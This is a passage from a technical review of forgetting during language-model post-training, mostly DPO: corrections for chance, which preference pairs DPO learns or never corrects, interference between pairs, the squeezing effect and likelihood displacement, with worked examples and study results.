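Unrecovered loss has a similar bias even when the model isn't guessing, because it depends on the best of several noisy estimates. If a prompt's true success rate is 50% at all eight checkpoints and 16 answers are sampled at each, the highest of the eight estimates will average about 68%. The formula will then give an average loss of about 18 percentage points, even though the true rate hasn't changed.

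To correct for this, Shen and colleagues split the answers at each checkpoint into two halves. They use one half to pick the best checkpoint and the other to estimate its success rate, then swap the halves and average the results. Lucky answers in the half used to pick the checkpoint therefore no longer inflate the estimate. The corrected figure tends to be too low, because they sometimes pick the wrong checkpoint, so a clearly positive result is good evidence of real forgetting.

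*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon and colleagues) corrects for guessing when there are only two measurements, before and after a stage of training. It assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses evenly among k options. With accuracy a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is then (1 − a)/(k − 1). Some of these lucky answers will turn into wrong ones after training:

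forgetting expected from chance = (1 − a before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a after)

The researchers subtract this from the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and set any negative result to zero. Suppose that accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 10% of the questions going from right to wrong and none the other way. Chance accounts for 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, which leaves 8% as corrected forgetting. (The paper gives about 6% for a similar example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

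The correction is rough. It assumes that questions the model guessed on before training are no harder than average afterwards. If the model still has to guess on all of them, it will get three-quarters wrong rather than 30%, and chance would account for 5% instead of 2%. The correction would then be too small. But a model that repeats its old guesses will flip less often than the formula predicts, which would make the correction too large. It is hard to know which error is larger without repeated answers to the same questions.

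Applying the same correction to reward accuracy, with k set to 2, would be a mistake because computing the probabilities of two fixed responses involves no guessing. A better baseline would be something like the random-update control that Toneva and colleagues used on images, which shows how often random changes to the weights flip a result.

### Forgetting across whole stages of training

The same researchers applied their corrected measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the range of overall results for each kind of training, as a percentage of questions. "Gained" refers to answers that went from wrong to right, again corrected for chance.

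| Stage of training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pre-training on maths (one model) | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model, with one exception | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

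The researchers describe most of this forgetting as low to moderate, and less than earlier work on catastrophic forgetting suggested. Larger models generally forgot less. The exception in the fourth row is a 7-billion-parameter maths model that forgot 21.4% and gained 6.7%, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random multilingual text. The researchers found no single factor that explained the wide range in the last row, although models trained on a broader mix of data seemed to do better.

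Forgetting was also uneven across subjects. After instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 forgot 25.3% of questions in the "culture" category, but only 5.9% in science and technology. The culture category consists of just two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so its result may not reflect culture in general. In mathematics, the same model gained 19.3% and forgot 7.3%.

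None of these comparisons isolates preference optimization, and the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning. The comparisons are more useful here as a warning about measurement, because some of the apparent forgetting came from how the researchers prompted the models. Models pre-trained on code seemed to have forgotten a lot when the researchers gave them prompts meant for chat assistants. Many of these models had put their answers inside code, where the scoring program could have trouble finding them. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples showing the expected format.

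## Which pairs does DPO learn, lose or never learn?

Two studies followed individual preference pairs through DPO training. Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly. Gao and colleagues tracked the reward margin and found that models learn pairs in much the same order from run to run. Neither study counted forgetting events, but they provide the best available evidence on which pairs DPO learns easily and which it barely learns.

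### Pairs that change rank

Chen and colleagues trained three open models (GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B), with three random seeds each, on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies from an assistant. During training, they repeatedly sorted a sample of 1,000 training pairs into four groups by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked the pair correctly.

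Because the reward margin measures change since training began, its sign is fixed in two of the four groups:

| Reference model | Current model | What happened | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Kept | Positive or negative |
| Right | Wrong | Lost | Always negative |
| Wrong | Right | Corrected | Always positive |
| Wrong | Wrong | Still wrong | Positive or negative |

The researchers focused on the point where held-out loss was lowest, since further training would overfit. For most GPT-2 and Pythia runs, this was the end of the first epoch. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had by then corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

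Before preference training, Pythia-2.8B ranks about 47% of the HH-RLHF training pairs correctly. If the reference model was similar, about 530 of the 1,000 pairs started out misranked, and DPO corrected at most about 50 of them. Ranking accuracy can therefore have risen by at most about five percentage points, minus any losses on pairs that started out correctly ranked.

Some pairs were lost, but the paper only plots the size of this group and gives no number. The average loss fell and the average reward margin rose in every group except this one. This contrast comes partly from how the groups are defined, because a pair counts as lost only if its margin is negative, which puts its loss above the starting value of 0.693.

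The sorting also misses some forgetting. It compares the current model only with the reference model, so a pair that goes from right to wrong and back to right returns to the "kept" group. The size of the lost group at the end of training is therefore a lower bound on the number of pairs the model forgot at any point.

### How far the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues explain the rarity of corrections with a short theorem. Let c be the amount by which the reference model favours the rejected response, in log-probability:

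c = log π₀(rejected) − log π₀(chosen)

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A c of 10 nats means that the reference model gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. The reward margin can then be written as

reward margin = β × [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) + c]

The ranking is correct when log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) is at least zero, and this happens exactly when the reward margin is at least βc. Since the DPO loss is −log σ(reward margin), which falls as the margin rises, the condition is equivalent to

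DPO loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

This completes the proof. With a β of 0.1, the requirements look like this:

| Reference model favours the rejected response by | Reward margin needed | Loss needed | Weight of the pair in updates at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 nat | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| 10 nats | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 10 nats, the loss has to fall to 0.313 before the trained model ranks the pair correctly. At 50 nats, it has to fall to 0.007, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient is about one seventy-fifth of what it was at the start, so training mostly stops correcting the pair before the ranking is right.

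By the same arithmetic, a pair that is ranked correctly at the start can stay that way even as its loss rises. If the reference model favours the chosen response by 10 nats, the ranking stays correct until the loss exceeds 1.313.

The theorem shows that the average loss can fall a long way without DPO correcting many of these pairs, but it doesn't prove that DPO can't correct them. With a smaller β, such as 0.01, a 50-nat pair is corrected once its loss falls to 0.474, and by then its weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.38. But the model still has to close the same 50-nat gap, and the smaller β also scales down each update.

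Gaps of 50 nats are not extreme when the two responses differ a lot in length. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The chosen reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model favours the rejected reply by 457.6 nats. With a β of 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the model favoured the chosen reply. The loss averaged 3.05 across three runs, well above its starting value, so in at least one run DPO made the model favour the rejected reply even more.

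This pair is hard mainly because one reply is much longer than the other. People may disagree somewhat about whether the user wanted more advice, but the 457-nat gap doesn't measure that disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that hard pairs were generally much longer than easy ones. They also found that the chosen response in easy pairs was usually clearly better, so ambiguity may play some part too.

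DPO can also fail to correct a pair when the gap is small. In another example, a user asks for suggestions on putting heavy things inside a piano. The chosen reply begins "Just call it a dumpster fire piano", while the rejected one contains a question about what the user means by heavy and a warning about damage. The reference model favours the rejected reply by only 0.26 nats, but the pair's average loss was 0.86, again above the starting value. The label looks doubtful, and other pairs in the dataset probably teach the model to prefer replies like the rejected one.

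### Is the reference model to blame?

If updates fade too early on misranked pairs, then preventing this should correct more rankings. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tested this. They call the fading "premature satisfaction" and propose a small change to DPO, called Hybrid-DPO. When the reference model favours the rejected response, their loss treats it as neutral, which amounts to setting c to zero:

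usual DPO margin = β × [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) + c]

Hybrid-DPO margin when c > 0 = β × [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)]

For the 10-nat pair in the table, the loss now starts at 1.313 and has fallen to 0.693 when the model begins to rank the pair correctly. The pair's weight starts at 0.73 and is still 0.50 at that point. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly keep the usual loss.

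Two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models were trained with the same settings except for the loss. The training data was UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which GPT-4 judged the responses. By the end of training, the DPO model ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly and the Hybrid-DPO model ranked 60.4% correctly. Fading updates therefore seem to be a cause of uncorrected rankings, but probably not the main one, since about 40% of pairs were still ranked wrongly without fading updates.

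A better reference model doesn't remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues measured the gap under three reference models, including one already trained on preferences with a method designed to raise the probability of chosen responses. Even that model ranked about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs wrongly.

Hybrid-DPO has a drawback when labels are wrong. If the reference model favours the rejected response because that response is better, ordinary DPO soon reduces its training signal, while Hybrid-DPO keeps training the model to prefer the worse response. The researchers acknowledge that severe label noise could make Hybrid-DPO worse than DPO in this respect.

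*FocalPO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It starts from Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO seldom corrects misranked pairs, and puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% for DPO, 27.2% for FocalPO and 29.3% for a version of Hybrid-DPO with the ordinary reference model. A model's answers can apparently improve whether or not training concentrates on correcting its rankings.

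### When the ranking should stay wrong

An uncorrected ranking is not always a failure of training. Chen and colleagues also worked out what a model would do if it perfectly optimized the objective using the true share of people, α, who prefer the chosen response:

log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) = (1/β) × log(α / (1 − α)) − c

The first term on the right is how far perfect training would widen the gap. If 60% of people prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, this term is about 4 nats. A model that initially gave the rejected response a log-probability 10 nats higher should therefore still give it the higher probability after training. Reversing that ranking would require at least 73% of people to prefer the chosen response, and reversing a 50-nat gap would require more than 99%.

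So the penalty for drifting from the reference model can outweigh a modest majority. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective can rank a pair wrongly, while the DPO loss on a recorded pair always pushes towards the chosen response. When a pair has only one recorded verdict, its loss has no minimum at 4 nats that would stop training there.

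This probably explains only some of the wrong rankings. On a dataset with four votes per pair, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would give four public models ranking accuracies of 93–99%, taking the median over a range of values for β. The models' actual accuracies were 40–42%.

The ideal figures are likely too high because Chen and colleagues treated a unanimous vote as a 99.9% majority. At a β of 0.1, a majority that large would reverse gaps of up to 69 nats. But if 80% of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it 41% of the time, and an 80% majority would reverse gaps of only up to 14 nats.

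Some pairs never become correct because other pairs outnumber them. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that during DPO, reward margins rose for pairs whose chosen response expressed a majority preference in the dataset, but stayed negative and kept falling for pairs whose chosen response expressed a minority preference. The model can't forget a pair it never learned, so counting forgetting events would miss this kind of conflict over values.

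### The order in which models learn pairs

Gao and colleagues tested whether some pairs are consistently harder to learn than others. They did 40 DPO runs on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and in each run they computed the learned step for 300 held-out pairs from a version of UltraFeedback. A pair's learned step is the training step at which its reward margin settles above 0.4. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the order of the pairs was similar across all runs, even though the training data varied.

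This is good evidence that difficulty doesn't depend only on which pairs a run includes and when it includes them. Difficulty may still depend on the model as well as the pair, because language models share much of their pre-training data and so may share weaknesses. Part of the agreement may also come from pairs that never stay above the threshold. These pairs have the highest possible learned step in every run, however differently their margins move.

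*Less is More* (2025) compared reward margins from DPO-trained models with score differences from a separate reward model. The DPO margins correlated strongly between models, but had almost no correlation with the reward model's score differences on any of four datasets. Many pairs had margins near zero, and the loss fell much more slowly on those pairs.

Computing learned steps for a whole dataset would take a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used validation loss instead. They split the dataset into random halves, trained a model on each half, and computed its DPO loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. The correlation between average validation loss and average learned step ranged from 0.923 to 0.934 across the four models.

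Learned step and validation loss should correlate highly because both depend on the reward margin. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a loss of 0.513, so any pair whose loss ends above 0.513 must have the highest possible learned step. Validation loss is a useful shortcut for ranking pairs by difficulty, but it uses only the final margin, so it doesn't show how often a pair switched between learned and not learned.

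### Why hard pairs hurt

Gao and colleagues then tested whether hard pairs help or harm training. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset from the company Argilla. They trained each model in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easiest to hardest, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. A reward model then compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

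All four models did better on both datasets when trained without the hard pairs. Leaving these pairs out mattered more than the order, since training on the easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted. In the sorted runs, the models improved at first and then got worse as training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall.

The researchers tested several explanations for this decline, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the Argilla dataset:

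- **Wrong labels.** They flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. The decline remained.
- **A sudden change in the data.** If the hard pairs are a different kind of data, moving to them could cause catastrophic forgetting. The researchers mixed random pairs into every batch so that the model saw both kinds throughout. This didn't help either.
- **A poor learning rate.** Raising or lowering it neither prevented the decline nor delayed it.

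The label test rules out that most of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, but not that a substantial minority are. If a quarter were mislabelled, flipping all the labels would correct that quarter and corrupt the rest. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, the researchers flipped only the labels that a reward model judged to be mistaken. Win rates rose by less than a percentage point, which is better evidence that label noise isn't the main problem.

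Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, from easiest to hardest, ten times each. The curves they fitted to the win rates peaked at the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. Some pairs that harm a small model therefore seem to help a larger one, which would be surprising if those pairs were simply mislabelled. However, the comparison covers only one model family and one dataset, and each peak depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

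The published examples suggest that hard pairs are a mixture. Near the point where performance starts to decline, the pairs had correct labels but required skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Some of the hardest pairs had wrong labels. In one mislabeled pair, the prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a text about World Cup tickets. The chosen answer is a gushing paragraph that starts with "Oh my gosh!", and the rejected answer is a plain "Yes".

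The easiest pairs look like the World Cup pair with the labels reversed. In all three printed examples, the chosen answer is plain and the rejected one is full of giggling and bouncing. A model that learns from the easy pairs to avoid this childish style will get the World Cup pair wrong. The two kinds of pair conflict, but the conflict does not seem to be one of human values. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the judgements, so a hard pair is not direct evidence that people disagree.

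Simple measurements did not identify the hard pairs. Hard pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative score differences from a reward model, but they overlapped heavily with easy pairs on both measures. The two groups also overlapped heavily in the differences between GPT-4's ratings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), however, reports a clear correlation between rating differences and validation loss. It argues that pairs with small rating differences are still useful if the training method suits them.

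### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues propose Selective DPO, which ranks pairs by validation loss, discards the hardest and trains on the rest from easiest to hardest. For UltraFeedback, they kept half the pairs. The table compares Selective DPO with ordinary DPO, with all figures given as percentages. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

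| Test | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The AlpacaEval gains are probably slightly inflated. The researchers chose to keep half the data based on earlier experiments with AlpacaEval's prompts, and they took the DPO scores from another team's paper. Selective DPO also favours longer answers, although most of the gain remains after adjusting for length. The gain on Arena-Hard is smaller but harder to attribute to these factors.

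Removing the hard pairs sharply lowered the Mistral model's mathematics score, and Gao and colleagues give two reasons. Many of the hard pairs involve mathematics, so the model got less practice. It also often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring program didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite, selecting pairs with small reward margins because they are difficult.

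### Rankings and margins together

The two main studies seem to conflict mostly because they define "correct" differently. Chen and colleagues found that DPO corrects few pairs, while Gao and colleagues found that models steadily learn them. With a β of 0.1, a pair that starts 10 nats in the wrong order reaches Gao and colleagues' threshold once training has closed 4 nats of that gap, but the model still ranks it wrong by 6 nats. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two ways of ordering a pair agreed only about half the time after DPO.

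The different definitions also explain why length mattered so much in one study and so little in the other. A long chosen response makes the reference model's starting gap large, and ranking accuracy includes that gap while the reward margin subtracts it.

A pair can have a high learned step because the model learns it slowly or because the model repeatedly forgets it, so neither result shows that hard pairs are unstable. In experiments by Toneva and colleagues, image classifiers tended to forget images more often if they had learned them late, but nobody has shown the same for preference pairs.

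The consistent order is, if anything, weak evidence against frequent oscillation. If a pair's margin kept crossing the threshold, the time of its last crossing should depend on which pairs the model had just trained on. Those pairs differed between runs, so the step at which the pair counts as learned would differ too. This argument doesn't apply to pairs that never settle above the threshold.

More recent work hasn't settled the question. Bhandari and colleagues measured the change in each pair's margin from the end of one DPO stage to the end of the next. This can show which pairs' margins fell after the training data changed, but not how often a pair changed within a stage. Gao and colleagues came closer, because computing a learned step requires a pair's margin after every update. With 300 pairs, 40 runs and up to 948 steps, that is up to about 11 million margins, enough to count forgetting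 events, but the paper reports only the last time each pair crossed the threshold.

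## Why can learning one pair undo another in DPO?

Each DPO update changes parameters that the model uses for all preference pairs, so training on one pair also moves the reward margins of others. If another pair's margin falls from above zero to below, the model has forgotten that pair. The DPO loss adds to this risk because pairs the model has already learned have little influence on later updates.

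### The weight of a pair

One DPO step on a pair with reward margin m changes the model's parameters by

change in parameters = η × σ(−m) × Φ

Here η is the learning rate, σ(−m) is the pair's weight, and Φ is the direction that raises the pair's margin fastest. In the simplified model that *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses, Φ is β times the difference between the features of the chosen response and those of the rejected one.

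If other updates lower a pair's margin from 2 to zero, its weight rises from 0.12 to 0.50, so the next step on that pair will restore some of the lost margin. But a single-epoch run uses each pair only once, so after that only updates on similar pairs can restore it.

The weights become more unequal with longer training. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) added up each pair's weight over DPO runs on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After one epoch, the top tenth of pairs held 11–12% of the total weight, barely more than an equal share. After three epochs, the top tenth held 44–52%.

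### Two pairs that conflict

If Φ stays roughly constant during training, a step on pair B changes the margin of pair A by

change in A's margin = η × σ(−B's margin) × (Φ of A · Φ of B)

The last factor is positive when training on the two pairs changes the model in similar ways, and negative when the changes are opposite. If it is zero, training on B does not affect A.

Suppose pair A favours a warm reply to someone nervous about a presentation, and pair B favours a blunt reply to someone nervous about an exam. The prompts are similar, but the labels are opposed. Let η times the last factor be 1 for each pair with itself and −0.8 between the two pairs. Real steps are far smaller. Training alternates between the pairs, starting with A.

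| Step | Trained on | Weight | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 2 | B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 3 | A | 0.49 | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| 4 | B | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 5 | A | 0.48 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| 6 | B | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 7 | A | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

The model forgets B twice, at steps 3 and 5, and never forgets A. If training started with B, it would forget A instead, so in this example only the order of the data determines which pair is unstable.

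From step 6 on, both margins stay positive because the pairs aren't exact opposites, so the model can learn to be warm about presentations and blunt about exams. If the −0.8 were −1, every gain for one pair would be an equal loss for the other, and learning each pair would keep undoing the other throughout training.

The weights matter more when the model has learned one pair well. Suppose A has a margin of 2 and B has a margin of −1.6, and both are in the same batch. A's own contribution raises its margin by 0.12, but B's lowers it by 0.83 × 0.8 = 0.67, so A's margin falls by 0.55 overall. The unlearned pair B has the larger effect because its weight is seven times as large.

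### How an update reaches other examples

The margin formula shows whether one pair helps or hurts another, but not which responses become more likely. For that, Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of an update into three factors. A model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. When the model trains on example u, its log-probabilities on another example o change by approximately

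change in log-probabilities on o ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

- **G(u)** is the gap between the model's current probabilities on u and the training target. It sets the direction and strength of the update.
- **K(o, u)** measures how similar the two examples are for the model. It compares how the logits of each respond to small changes in the parameters. If K is near zero, the update hardly affects o.
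- **A(o)** converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the logit of one token lowers the probability of the others.

In DPO each pair has two such gaps, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected:

change on o ≈ −η × A(o) × [K(o, chosen) × G(chosen) − K(o, rejected) × G(rejected)]

Both gaps include β and the pair's weight as factors.

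Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. Training on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other pictures of a 4, but also for pictures of a 9, which look similar. Predictions for pictures that look quite different barely change. Training on one example therefore helps similar examples that have the same correct answer and harms similar examples that have a different one.

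For a single small update, the formula is a proven approximation whose error shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Applying it to a whole training run also requires assuming that the relative influence of examples on one another stays fairly stable, which Ren and Sutherland support with experiments but don't prove.

They also looked for such spillover in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During supervised fine-tuning, a model became steadily more likely to answer one question with the answer to another from the training set. During DPO, rephrased versions of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrased versions of the chosen ones, although the model had not trained on either set of rephrasings.

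### Training on many pairs at once

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether pairs disturb one another. Using 64 prompts, it compared a DPO step on a single pair with a DPO step on all the pairs together. The single-pair step made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also made a close paraphrase of the chosen response more likely, but hardly changed the probability of an unrelated response. The step on all the pairs made many of the chosen responses less likely.

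Kim and colleagues also proved a theorem that a response gains probability if it wins more often in the data than the model predicts. A chosen response that appears in only one pair wins every time, so its probability should rise. But the proof in effect treats responses as independent, and the researchers suggest that the observed decline comes from "semantic spillover" between related responses. This is a reasonable guess, but some of the decline may be overshoot, because the joint step added up the gradients of all the pairs and so was much larger than the step for any single pair.

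Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, worked out exactly when one pair pushes down another's chosen response. They assumed that every response is one token long and that the model's internal representation of each prompt can change freely. The effect on a prompt's chosen token from training on another prompt is then proportional to the other pair's weight, the similarity of the two prompts, and a coefficient:

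coefficient = [1 if the two chosen tokens match] − [1 if this chosen token is the other pair's rejected token] + P(other rejected token) − P(other chosen token)

The model assigns both probabilities for the first prompt. Prompt similarity was positive for every pair of prompts the researchers checked in one dataset, so a negative coefficient usually means a loss.

Suppose the preferred token in the first pair is "Yes" and the rejected token is "No", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If a second pair reverses this preference, the coefficient is −1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.7. A second pair can also harm what was learned from the first without contradicting it. If its preferred token is "Maybe" and its rejected token is "Never", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 on the first prompt, the coefficient is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08.

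Subtracting the formula for the rejected token from the one for the chosen token gives the change in the margin, and everything cancels except the terms for matching tokens. The "Maybe" pair therefore makes "Yes" less likely without changing its lead over "No", while the contradicting pair reduces both the likelihood of "Yes" and its lead. In this simplified setting, one pair can make the model forget another, by the margin definition, only if the two share a token. Long responses share many tokens and phrases, so real pairs have many more ways to interfere with each other.

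Other evidence suggests that interference in DPO is modest. Sasaki and Sato compared training on helpfulness pairs with training on other preference data, using two sizes of GPT-2. By their measure, DPO caused 11 to 35 times less interference between datasets than supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this partly to the chosen and rejected responses sharing words, whose effects on the parameters cancel out. Some of the difference may come from the measure itself, because it includes the factor β in the DPO vectors but not in the fine-tuning vectors. The measure also averages over a whole dataset, so strong positive and negative effects on individual pairs could cancel out.

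Training on some pairs can raise the margins of others as well as lower them. In one of the two-stage runs by Bhandari and colleagues, harmlessness training raised the margins of 39.3% of held-out helpfulness pairs, although the average margin fell. None of these studies traced an individual forgetting event to the update that caused it, so interference between pairs is a well-supported but undemonstrated explanation of forgetting in DPO.

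### The squeezing effect

Training can also make a chosen response less likely because of how softmax distributes probability. Suppose the model is choosing between four tokens, and one training step pushes down the least likely, which has a probability of 0.01, without directly pushing up any other. If the logits can move freely and the step size is 1, the rejected token's logit falls by 0.99, and each other token's logit rises by that token's own current probability.

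| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 70% | 80.3% |
| Chosen token | 20% | 13.9% |
| Another token | 9% | 5.6% |
| Rejected token | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token's probability was already near zero, so nearly all of the ten percentage points that the most likely token gained came from the chosen token and the other alternative. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of a likely token is much less harmful. If the rejected token were the one at 70%, the same step would lower it to about 60% and raise all the others.

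For a simple classifier with a softmax output, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected option always loses probability and that the most likely of the other options always gains it. They describe the rest of the squeezing effect as trends. It tends to be worse when the rejected option is already unlikely and when the model concentrates its probability on a few options. In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response partly offsets the effect, and they acknowledge that the effect is more complicated for sequences of tokens. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning.

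To see where the probability went in DPO, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's most probable next token at every position in each chosen response. Over eight epochs, the total for these tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the probability of nearly every other response they tracked fell. The most probable tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. The researchers suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training, but they didn't test this directly.

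### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues define "likelihood displacement" as a fall in the preference loss during which the chosen responses become less likely on average. The decline may come late. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of a chosen response rose slowly under DPO and then fell, while that of the rejected response fell throughout.

Displacement can happen without a conflict between pairs. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each of the two responses was a single token. The table gives the largest fall in the probability of the preferred token during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

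| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". In the other three rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made it more likely to give an opposite or very different answer.

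This happens because of how models represent tokens. Each token has an unembedding, a list of numbers that the model compares with its internal state to compute the token's logit. Razin and colleagues prove, again for a simplified model, that the tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings point in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Suppose one of these numbers measures agreement, and the chosen token "No" has −1 while the rejected token "Never" has −1.5. Subtracting cancels the negative meaning that both tokens share and leaves +0.5, which points towards agreement, so "Yes" gains.

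The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. They had each model write pairs of answers to such requests, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained each model on its own pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so much of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another.

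Displacement occurred even though these models had written both responses in every pair. This also complicates the advice that follows from the squeezing effect, which is to use responses the model is likely to write so that training does not push down unlikely ones.

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, giving one total for the chosen response, H₊, and one for the rejected response, H₋. Their CHES score is

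CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. When the researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the probability of the chosen responses fell more for sets with higher scores and rose for the lowest-scoring sets. For the refusal data, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also raised the rate, but keeping more lowered it.

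### Forgetting that the reward margin misses

The reward margin depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so it can grow while both responses become less likely. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and the rejected response by 8, a β of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.1 × (−2 + 8) = 0.6. The pair counts as learned, although the model is now about seven times less likely to write the chosen response.

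Much larger declines occur in practice. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) used DPO to train Pythia-410M, a small language model, on HH-RLHF. The log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses widened by an average of 14.45 nats, but the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 11.90 nats. This decline makes a typical chosen response about 150,000 times less likely.

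A model can therefore stop doing what a pair was meant to teach without a forgetting event appearing in a log of reward margins. In the refusal experiment, a model could keep favouring the better of two refusals while it began to comply with the request. Ranking accuracy can miss this change too, because it also compares only the two recorded responses.

Counting every fall in the chosen response's probability as forgetting would overstate how much the model forgets, because the lost probability may have gone to an equally good paraphrase. The only way to tell is to check the answers the model generates.

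### Attempts to prevent the damage

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to make rejected responses more likely before DPO starts. They did supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair, then ran DPO as usual. After four epochs of DPO, this model's answers beat those of a normally trained one 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude. After six epochs, the figures dropped to 67% and 54%.

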